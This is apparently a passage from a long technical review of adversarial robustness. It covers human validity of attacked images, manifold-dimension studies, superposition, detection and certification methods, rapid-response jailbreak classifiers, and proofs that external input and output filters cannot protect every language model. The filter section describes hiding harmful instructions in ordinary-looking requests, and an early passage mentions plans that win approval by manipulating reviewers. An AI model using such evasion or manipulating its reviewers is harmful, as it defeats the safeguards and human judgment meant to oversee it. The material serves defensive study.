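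The same question applies to the invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found among the attacked CIFAR-10 images that their record-setting model misclassified. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelers (three people and GPT-4) labeled it correctly, or if one of the people did with high confidence. On all the pictures the model misclassified, the three people's average accuracy fell by 25 points after the attack, and each person's fell by at least 21. The team also found early signs that attacks during training create invalid pictures. If they do, adversarial training sometimes teaches the network a label that people would reject.

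The choice between these candidates matters for a model trained to judge an AI system's plans. If a good plan is whatever people approve of, a plan that wins approval by manipulating its reviewers counts as good. If plans are instead good because of their results, reviewers can be mistaken about them, and a model trained on their approval can learn their mistakes.

### Categories without a sharp border

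Exact learning also assumes that every input has a correct label. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) studies what happens when people can't tell some inputs apart. Suppose people notice a difference in brightness only if it is at least 2%. A chain of 233 steps, each too small to notice, then leads from a dim lamp to one a hundred times as bright. A classifier that calls the first lamp "dim" and the last one "bright" has to switch somewhere along the chain, and there it gives different answers to two lamps that look the same to everyone.

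Kamberov proves this in general. If such chains connect all inputs, every classifier that uses at least two labels gives different labels to some pair of indistinguishable inputs. If the inputs fall into groups with no chain between them, a classifier can avoid this by giving each group a single label, but only if there are at least as many groups as labels.

Digital pictures probably don't fall into separate groups. Anyone can turn one 32 by 32 color picture into any other by changing one value by one step at a time. This takes at most 783,360 changes, each too small to notice. So even an ideal classifier would have to give different labels to some pictures that people can't tell apart.

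This is less damaging than it sounds, because an adversarial example requires a clear correct answer. Halfway along a chain from a panda to a gibbon, the picture is a blend, and neither label is clearly wrong. A model could still be right about every clear panda and every clear gibbon. If we add a third answer, "unclear", the model must still switch between "panda" and "unclear" somewhere, but that switch usually does less harm. For vague categories, then, we can only require a model to be right on inputs that have a right answer.

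Other categories may have a sharp but extremely irregular border. A business either makes a profit or doesn't, but a tiny change in its plan can lead to a different decision later and reverse the outcome. Some people who discuss alignment doubt that any model could be robust on such a category. Others reply that a model can learn a border that isn't smooth, and that current training methods may be at fault.

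### Right answers and understanding

Even a model that labeled every clear picture correctly might not understand what a panda is. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a human, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who compiled the list did all the thinking. If Block is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

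The equivalent for pictures is a table that lists every possible image with its correct label. A common objection is that no such table could exist. For 32 by 32 color images, it would need $256^{3072}$ entries, or about $10^{7398}$, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real system that labels every image correctly must therefore use regularities in the images. Block answered this objection in advance: the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument targets a behavioral definition of intelligence. That answer protects Block's point about definitions, but the objection is still a good one when the question is what we can infer about a real network from its correct answers.

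But ruling out giant tables doesn't rule out simple procedures. Gilmer and colleagues' perfect network for the two spheres only transforms the coordinates, squares the results and adds them up. Few people would say it understands spheres. No comparably simple procedure is known for pandas, so a network that recognized them in every pose, drawing and costume would have to represent a great deal about how pandas look. It still might not represent what they eat or that they are alive, which are also part of what people mean by "panda".

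An attacker could not fool a lookup table that gave the correct answer for every input, so correct answers would be enough if safety were the only goal. But it is hard to know whether a model always answers correctly, because it can pass millions of random tests with most of its rule wrong, as one did on the two spheres. Confidence about untested inputs has to come from something other than random tests, such as a proof or evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

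## Measurements of how closely robust networks match human concepts

Researchers can study how a network reaches its answers by comparing the images it accepts as examples of a class with the images people accept. If full robustness requires learning the true concept, these two sets should become more alike as networks become more robust.

### Features that people can recognize

Early comparisons looked at a network's representation of an image, meaning the activations in the layer just before the class scores. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took a source photograph $x_1$ and an unrelated target photograph $x_2$. They then changed the source until its representation $R$ was as close as possible to the target's:

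$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

One experiment altered a source image until a network's representation of it matched that of a target image. With an ordinary network, the altered image still looked almost exactly like the source. With an adversarially trained network, it came to look like the target, and the changes had to be much larger than any used in training. The same happened even with photographs of things outside the training classes, so training against small perturbations had changed how the network represents images in general.

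Engstrom and colleagues also altered pictures by following the gradient to raise one activation at a time. In ordinary networks this usually produced meaningless patterns, while in robust networks it produced recognizable features, whatever the starting picture. They suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that people also ignore, which pushes it toward the features people use. Their evidence was example pictures, and they did not test whether other people could recognize the features.

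Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with noise and changed it until the activations it produced at a chosen layer of a network matched those produced by a natural photograph. From that layer on, the network responds to the result, called a model metamer, almost exactly as it does to the photograph. About 20 people per experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten ordinary networks, people did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers. Many of these metamers looked like noise. The results were similar for sound metamers from networks trained to recognize speech.

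Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, but training on random noise of the same size did not. People still recognized late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks less well than real photographs.

Greater robustness also did not reliably make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With only 25 networks, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, though a very strong one probably would not. Feather and colleagues also found that people recognized one network's metamers much better than another's, even though the two networks were about equally robust.

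This is possible because an unrecognizable metamer is close to an invariance error, which a test of robustness to small perturbations doesn't detect. Other networks usually couldn't recognize an ordinary network's late-layer metamers either, so much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these differences between networks.

### Counting the dimensions of a concept

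In March 2026, Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli made a much stronger claim about the link between robustness and human concepts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that a network can't become fully robust until its perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts do. For images with $D$ input values between 0 and 1, the manifold of a class $c$ is

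$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $x$. The researchers collected samples of these images like this:

1. They started with an image of random noise.
2. They changed the pixel values slightly in the direction that most raised the probability of the class.
3. They reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
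4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until the probability passed 90%.

They estimated the number of dimensions from up to a million samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction, the ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of exactly 10.

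The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbor, $r_1$, with its distance to the second nearest, $r_2$. On a $d$-dimensional surface, a fraction $1-\mu^{-d}$ of samples have $r_2/r_1$ at most $\mu$. The second neighbor is typically about 3.5% farther away than the nearest in 20 dimensions, but only about 0.14% farther in 500. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

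For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the nearest-neighbor method gave at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. The participation ratios are further apart:

| Network and image size | Input values | Ratio for the network | Ratio for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
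| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The researchers counted an image as part of CLIP's manifold for a text if it scored at least 0.6, about twice what a real photograph usually scores against a simple caption. They found such images for "a photo of a bedroom" and for the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Both sets looked like noise and had about the same number of dimensions, so the measurement could not distinguish a text that describes something from one that doesn't.

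Salvatore and colleagues also measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. The more robust networks tended to have manifolds with fewer dimensions, and a set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged a participation ratio of about 250. For some classes the ratio was lower still, and a few of those classes gave recognizable samples:

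| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio by class | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None recognizable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognizable for these two classes |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognizable for these three classes |

The search started from noise and nothing in it favored natural-looking images, yet it produced a recognizable deer. This agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found and is good evidence that adversarial training teaches networks something about how animals look.

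### From dimension to distance

The paper's explanation for the trend is that a set with more dimensions fills more of the space, so an attacker starting from any image has less far to go. To work this out, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval, placed at random among all images with $D$ input values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

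$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its radii. The first term covers the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The image and the ellipsoid's center are both random, so they differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each of those directions. In the other $d$ directions, the image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the center, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts. The second term is approximate because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

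In simulations with 3,072 input values, the squared distance from a random image to an ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. Two random images are a squared distance of 512 apart, so an ellipsoid with few dimensions is hardly closer to a random image than another random image is.

The real networks followed the same pattern. When searches started from random noise, the average squared distance to an accepted image was about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. Distances were slightly smaller when searches started from natural photographs, but they followed the same trend across networks.

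But the ellipsoid model does not explain why tiny perturbations are enough. A change of 8/255 to every input value has a squared length of only about 3, far too small to reach an ellipsoid at a squared distance of 50. The researchers chose the size of the full-dimensional ellipsoid to match their estimate of the standard network's manifold. The real manifold comes much closer to most images than this ellipsoid does, so it must spread through the space more thoroughly.

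### Problems with the dimension estimates

Starting from noise has a large effect on the participation ratio. Even noise that nobody has changed gets nearly the maximum score. For $N$ images of pure noise with $D$ input values, the expected ratio is about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}$$

With a million images, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10-sized images and 130,800 for ImageNet-sized ones. The paper's figures for standard networks are almost the same. If the search barely has to change the noise before the network is confident, the samples will have nearly as many dimensions as the noise did. The high ratio then mostly follows from the short distances, so the paper's two main predictions about dimension and distance are not independent tests.

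One critic of the paper repeated the sampling, starting from solid-color images, and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbor estimate of about 13. The critic doesn't think these figures are right either, but they show how much both methods depend on the starting images.

An older method starts from a training photograph instead of noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used the fact that two randomly placed flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In a room, a plane and a line usually meet, while two lines usually miss each other. To measure the region of images that a network assigns to a chosen class, they took random slices through a training photograph from a different class. They increased the dimension of the slices until a search reliably found images to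 which the network gave a 50% probability of belonging to the chosen class. If this takes $d^*$ dimensions, the class region has roughly $3072 - d^*$ dimensions, where 3072 is the dimension of the image space.

For a standard network, every CIFAR-10 class had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure, which supports the paper's claim that these regions are enormous. The result also partly answers the objection that a set can have many dimensions but hardly any volume, because the method measures how large a region looks from the starting photograph and would give a tiny, distant region a low score.

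But volume is different from dimension. If a cube in 3,072 dimensions shrinks by 1% along each side, it keeps all its dimensions but only about one 25-trillionth of its volume. Salvatore and colleagues infer from the dimensions that networks accept "exponentially many" images that people would not. This is very likely true of ordinary networks, but the dimensions alone can't prove it.

The estimate for people is also too low, because it covers only natural photographs, while the estimate for networks covers every image they accept. A cat photograph with faint static on it still shows a cat, and the static can vary in all 3,072 directions. The same critic added noise that left the object recognizable, which raised both human estimates to about 250, close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks. The gap between networks and people therefore depends heavily on which images the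 human estimates include. Because the result varies with the amount of noise added, it doesn't show that robust networks match people.

### Whether low dimension makes networks robust

The comparison of 18 networks shows a correlation, and none of those networks was trained specifically to have a lower dimension. Adversarial training might separately lower the dimension and raise robustness. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds, without showing them any attacks, and see whether they became more robust.

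The 90% threshold may account for part of the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the test photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A typical cat photograph that a robust network classifies correctly is therefore outside that network's cat manifold. The search failed to reach 90% confidence for one class in the record-holding network.

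Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. If a developer divides all of a network's class scores by 2 before turning them into probabilities, the network gives the same answer to every image but with less confidence. Its accuracy under attack stays the same, yet fewer images pass the threshold and the search has to go farther to reach it. Comparing networks at thresholds matched to their usual confidence would show how much of the trend remains.

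The 2022 study found the opposite relationship for other kinds of robustness. Among many networks trained with different settings, those whose class regions had more dimensions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and networks trained on more data also had regions with more dimensions. Both results can be correct, because random noise is a different test from an attack, but together they show that fewer dimensions are not always better.

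Fort and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which leave no concept to learn. The class regions of these networks had fewer dimensions than those of networks trained on the correct labels. A low dimension therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the right concept, or any concept.

A network with few dimensions could also have the wrong ones. To check this, Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in a network's accepted images with those in natural photographs. For the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly greater than chance. Samples from these networks had a more natural balance of coarse and fine detail than samples from ordinary networks, but they still didn't match photographs.

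The evidence also doesn't show that considerable robustness requires a low dimension. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios in the thousands for every class, and its samples looked like noise. The paper argues that robust accuracy can't get close to 100% without lowering the dimension. That may be true, but no existing network is robust enough to test it.

### Many features in few dimensions

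Another line of work explains adversarial examples by the way networks store information. A layer with 512 activations has 512 dimensions, whatever the size of the image. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any given image, but an attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary images never contain.

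Suppose a network has to pick which of four classes has the most evidence, but has only two dimensions to store it in. It represents "cat" as east, "dog" as north, "truck" as west and "ship" as south, so evidence for a truck cancels evidence for a cat. If an image has 1.0 units of evidence for a cat and 0.9 for a dog, the network correctly outputs "cat". An attacker who adds 0.15 units of truck evidence lowers the cat score to 0.85, and the network outputs "dog", although the cat still has the most evidence. With four dimensions, each class could have its own dimension and this attack would not work.

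In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when they began to represent more features than they had dimensions. The researchers hesitated to say how much this superposition explains in practice, since other theories account for adversarial examples without it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship between how many features a network stores and how easily it can be attacked, in both directions. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made each feature rarer, the networks stored more of them and mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training led the networks to store fewer features.

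For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces packing, and they had to measure packing indirectly. They trained a second network to rebuild ResNet18's activations from a small number of active features. The second network rebuilt the activations better for more robust versions of ResNet18, as expected if those versions pack in fewer features. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation, but they acknowledge that the measure may miss part of what is happening.

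Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. Their small networks did a version of the four-class task above, with more classes. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the best small perturbation points in the direction

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that turns the input into the layer's activations, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues then ran a standard attack that knew nothing of this formula. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, its perturbations matched the prediction with a similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced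 no adversarial examples.

The same theory helps explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another. Separately trained networks can pack their features in different arrangements, and when they did, only 5% of attacks worked on a second network. When the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks worked on the second network.

The evidence is weaker for real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. They predicted how much each attack would change the scores of the eight classes other than the original and the target. When the layer packed the ten classes into 2 dimensions, the predicted and measured changes had an average correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Packing in that layer is therefore enough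 to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't the only cause. Earlier layers may also pack features together, and the attacks may exploit other weaknesses.

In the small networks, each class has a direction that broadly matches the right concept, and accuracy on ordinary inputs is above 95%. The errors come from packing the evidence into too little space. An adversarial example alone therefore doesn't show that a network relies on the wrong features. If packing is also a major cause of errors in large networks, making them robust may require more room for the features they already have, which would reduce the efficiency gained from packing.

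## Ways to be safe without learning the whole concept

A model that was right on every input would be safe from adversarial examples, but a system may be safe without meeting that standard. A model can decline to answer, or be right only near ordinary inputs. Developers can also accept some errors if they can repair them quickly, keep them from doing much harm, or show that they are extremely rare.

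### Declining to answer

The abstaining learner that Lechner and colleagues studied is useful only if the rules that fit its training data soon agree on nearly all inputs. For some classes as simple as rectangles, reaching that agreement can take exponentially many examples.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, removed this condition by showing the learner the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which ones to answer. Their attacker knows the training data, the true concept and the learner's algorithm, and can replace any test input with anything at all. The learner then follows an algorithm called Rejectron:

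1. It picks a rule $h$ from a known class that fits the labeled training examples.
2. It looks for another rule $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch.
3. If it finds one, it abstains wherever $c$ and $h$ disagree. It then repeats step 2, counting only disagreements on inputs it still plans to answer.
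4. When it finds no more such rules, it answers the remaining inputs with $h$.

The true concept belongs to the class and agrees with $h$ on all the training examples. If $h$ were still wrong on more than $\epsilon$ of the batch, the true concept would qualify as $c$, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The learner therefore limits its errors without identifying the true concept. It also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs of the same kind.

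With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and a class of VC dimension $d$, the following limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The limit applies to both the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original, unaltered test inputs on which it would abstain. For $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 5.9% with 100,000 examples and 2.0% with a million. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 600 million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no learner can do much better.

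The learner has to see a large batch of inputs before it answers any of them, which is the main drawback. That could suit a website that checks each day's uploads for banned images, but not a self-driving car. The batch is necessary because an attacker who finds a single error can submit it repeatedly, and a system that judges each input separately will make the same mistake every time. In one experiment, the researchers copied misclassified handwritten letters thousands of times each, with one pixel slightly changed. An existing method that judged letters one at a time had an error rate of 77% on the attacked test set, compared with 0.02% on ordinary letters. A simple version of the new approach, which learned to tell the test batch from the training data, kept both errors and needless abstentions low.

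The guarantee doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner declines, so an attacker who alters every input may be able to prevent it from answering at all. A 2% error rate on a million inputs also allows 20,000 errors, which is too many if one error is enough to cause a disaster. The guarantee also requires the true concept to be in the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no learner can guarantee that its errors and its needless abstentions both stay below about 3.5%.

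### Detecting attacked inputs

Most practical detectors judge one input at a time, looking for signs that someone has altered it. This seems easier than working out the correct label, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a detector labels an original input $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone can then build a classifier that always gives the correct label within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$:

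1. If the detector accepts the altered input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input for any input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

The search always succeeds because the original input is within range. Whatever it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an input and mislabels it. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

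The proof does not account for computing time. For a 32 by 32 color picture and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the classifier may have to search about $10^{2931}$ images, so a practical detector could still be much easier to build than a practical classifier. But the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that data is what current robust classifiers lack. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image, but they fail on new ones. Tramèr knows of no way to make a classifier more robust by spending more computation on each answer. This now seems possible for language models, since OpenAI's reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer.

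Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy, counting rejected attacks as successes, for Euclidean changes of up to 2.9 on CIFAR-10. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers tested most of these detectors only on fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already bypassed ten detectors, many of which missed even attacks designed without knowledge of the detector.

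In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) test their detector against attackers who know how it works. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. They set the threshold so that the system rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

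The table shows how often the detector accepted images that had already fooled the classifier. The older detectors faced attacks designed specifically for them.

| Dataset | New detector, 8/255 per value | Older detectors, 8/255 per value | New detector, Euclidean limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 98% to 100% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 97% to 99% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 99.7% to 100% | 38% |

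The new detector is a clear improvement, but attacks still succeed more than half the time under the limit used in training, and nearly always on two datasets under the other limit. Almost all of the improvement came from training the verifier on attacks. Without that step, 99.8% of attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. The verifier learns to give attacked images their original label, so it is an adversarially trained classifier. This fits Tramèr's conclusion that good detection and robust classification require much the same thing.

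### Proofs that hold within a radius

A model can also give up being right far from ordinary inputs in exchange for a mathematical guarantee nearby. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, this answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

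$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve, as before.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes stay the same. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the shift. A shift of length $r$ then lowers the winner's share from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. With two classes, the answer is safe until this share falls to one half, at $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

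For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, and the runner-up gets the other 1%. The radius is then $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$. An attacker could change one color value from 0 to 1 without changing the answer. But changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 each gives a distance of about 1.5, which is outside the radius. The invisible changes to the panda photograph were about that large.

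The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the radius. The model's answer may stay correct much farther out, or it may change just beyond the limit. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels a lot, so a rotated picture usually falls outside the radius. Within the radius, the proof shows only that the answer stays the same, so it can certify a wrong answer, or one that should have changed, as happened with the altered MNIST digits.

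Certifying a larger radius takes many more noisy copies, because the system has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, it can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence. A radius of $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. Stronger noise also increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

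Other methods certify robustness to any perturbation that changes each pixel value by no more than a set limit. Tramèr cites a classifier certified on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 4/255 and a detector certified on 37% at 8/255. The detector covers changes twice as large with almost the same accuracy, as the theorem on detection would suggest.

### Repairing the model after an attack

Developers can accept that a new attack will work for a while, rather than try to resist every attack in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) sets two limits on the model's loss under the worst attack discovered so far. A looser limit applies during a grace period after a new attack is discovered, and a stricter one applies the rest of the time. The model therefore needs some resistance to attacks it has never seen,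 and the developers have to repair it before the grace period ends.

Dai and colleagues train a model against one kind of attack, then train it further each time a new kind appears. The initial training took 100 passes through the data, and each later round took 10. But further training can make the model less robust to earlier attacks. They proved that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's class scores, plus a small term for sampling error. They therefore penalize large changes in these scores during both the initial and later training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 5.48% when an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under each of three attacks, which were pixel changes of limited total size, slight warping and recoloring. In separate tests of the later training, the penalty raised accuracy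 against all known attacks by up to 7.85%.

Repairs to language models can be faster, because the developer can leave the model alone and retrain a small filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Rapid Response* that a developer had seen just one example of each new kind of jailbreak. They had a language model write many variations on these examples, then trained a classifier to block them. This cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of jailbreak, and by more than 15 for a set of less similar ones. The second result shows that a repair can block more than the attacks that prompted it, which matters more because attackers will change their methods.

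Both approaches are reactive, so the first attacks succeed. That is acceptable if someone notices the attacks soon, if the harm is small or reversible, and if finding a new attack takes longer than making a repair. Spam usually meets all three conditions. Giving out instructions for a biological weapon fails the condition on harm, because nobody can take them back. A learned judge may fail the condition on noticing, because people might not realize that it has approved a bad plan. The Go programs failed the condition on repair time, because retrained attackers kept beating the repaired versions with a fraction of the computation.

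### Systems that tolerate wrong answers

Sometimes it's cheaper to change the rest of the system than to make the model robust. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that this is true for most companies. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, making it robust lowers its accuracy by $z$, and a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks. The paper's calculation favors the robust model by assuming that attacks always fool the ordinary model but don't reduce the robust model's accuracy.

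If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is worthwhile only if $z < pA$, where $z$ is the accuracy it gives up, $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, and $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model's accuracy must be above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 points. Bunzel measured average gaps of 4 to 14 points between robust and ordinary image classifiers of the same design. Even a 4-point gap would be worthwhile only if more than 4.2% of inputs were attacks.

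The result changes if a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, as it might when a thief sends a fraudulent loan abroad. Rearranging the same equation gives

$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

For $k = 100$ and the same values of $A$ and $p$, a robust model is worthwhile even if it loses up to 48 points of accuracy. So whether a company needs one depends mostly on how much harm an attack can do, which the company can often reduce directly. For instance, it could let a model approve only small loans and send the rest to a person.

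A system's operator can also make attacks rarer. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card to sign up, adding hand-written rules, and retraining the model regularly so that attacks prepared for the old version stop working. They also recommend auditing a random sample of answers to estimate $p$, the share of inputs that are attacks. If an audit of 1,000 inputs finds no attacks, $p$ is probably below 0.3%. Many published attacks also look less practical against a whole system. For example, one uses a printed sticker on a hat to prevent face recognition, but a guard would notice the sticker.

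Some products do need a robust model. Attackers could take apart their own copies of Cylance's antivirus software. They found strings that the program treated as signs of a harmless file and added them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues found few alternatives to robust machine learning in this case, because Cylance couldn't control how attackers used their copies.

Their case also assumes that attackers who know little about a model usually fail, and they cite tests in which such attacks worked at most 33% of the time. This assumption looks less safe in 2026, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had higher success rates against commercial models that they never queried while preparing the images. The calculation also uses average costs, which are a poor guide when a single error could be catastrophic.

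Several layers of checks can help, but only if they fail independently. If they do, two checks that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss one in 10,000. Two similar neural networks may do much worse, because an image that fools one often fools the other. A spending limit or a human reviewer is less likely to miss the same attacks.

### Limits of external filters

Developers often put one filter in front of a language model to block harmful requests and another behind it to block harmful answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can't protect every model. The proofs rely on standard assumptions from cryptography about which problems take a long time to solve.

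Their main theorem concerns a request filter that runs much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there is some model, and some source of harmful requests to it, that the filter can't distinguish from the harmless ones. This is because only the model has enough computing time to recover the instruction hidden in a harmful request. Blocking strange-looking requests wouldn't help, since the harmful ones look ordinary. Filters that rewrite requests face a similar limit.

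A second theorem covers filters on answers. For any model, there is another of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies only to harm that is hard to judge from the answer, because a filter can block answers that are easy to recognize as harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. A filter for such plans would need much of the concept that the developers had hoped to avoid learning.

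These theorems rule out a general proof that an external filter makes any model safe. But they are worst-case results. Ball and colleagues built the models in the proofs to defeat filters, and they acknowledge that these models behave in contrived ways. The theorems don't imply that filters fail on the models people use, and Constitutional Classifiers have stopped most attempts to get past them.

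Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's architecture and weights. A slower, more capable filter could fall outside the first theorem, but they object that developers would then have to make sure the filter itself was aligned. A monitor that reads the model's activations is not an external filter in their sense, so the theorems don't cover it, but they don't show that such a monitor would work.

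### Estimating the chance of rare failures

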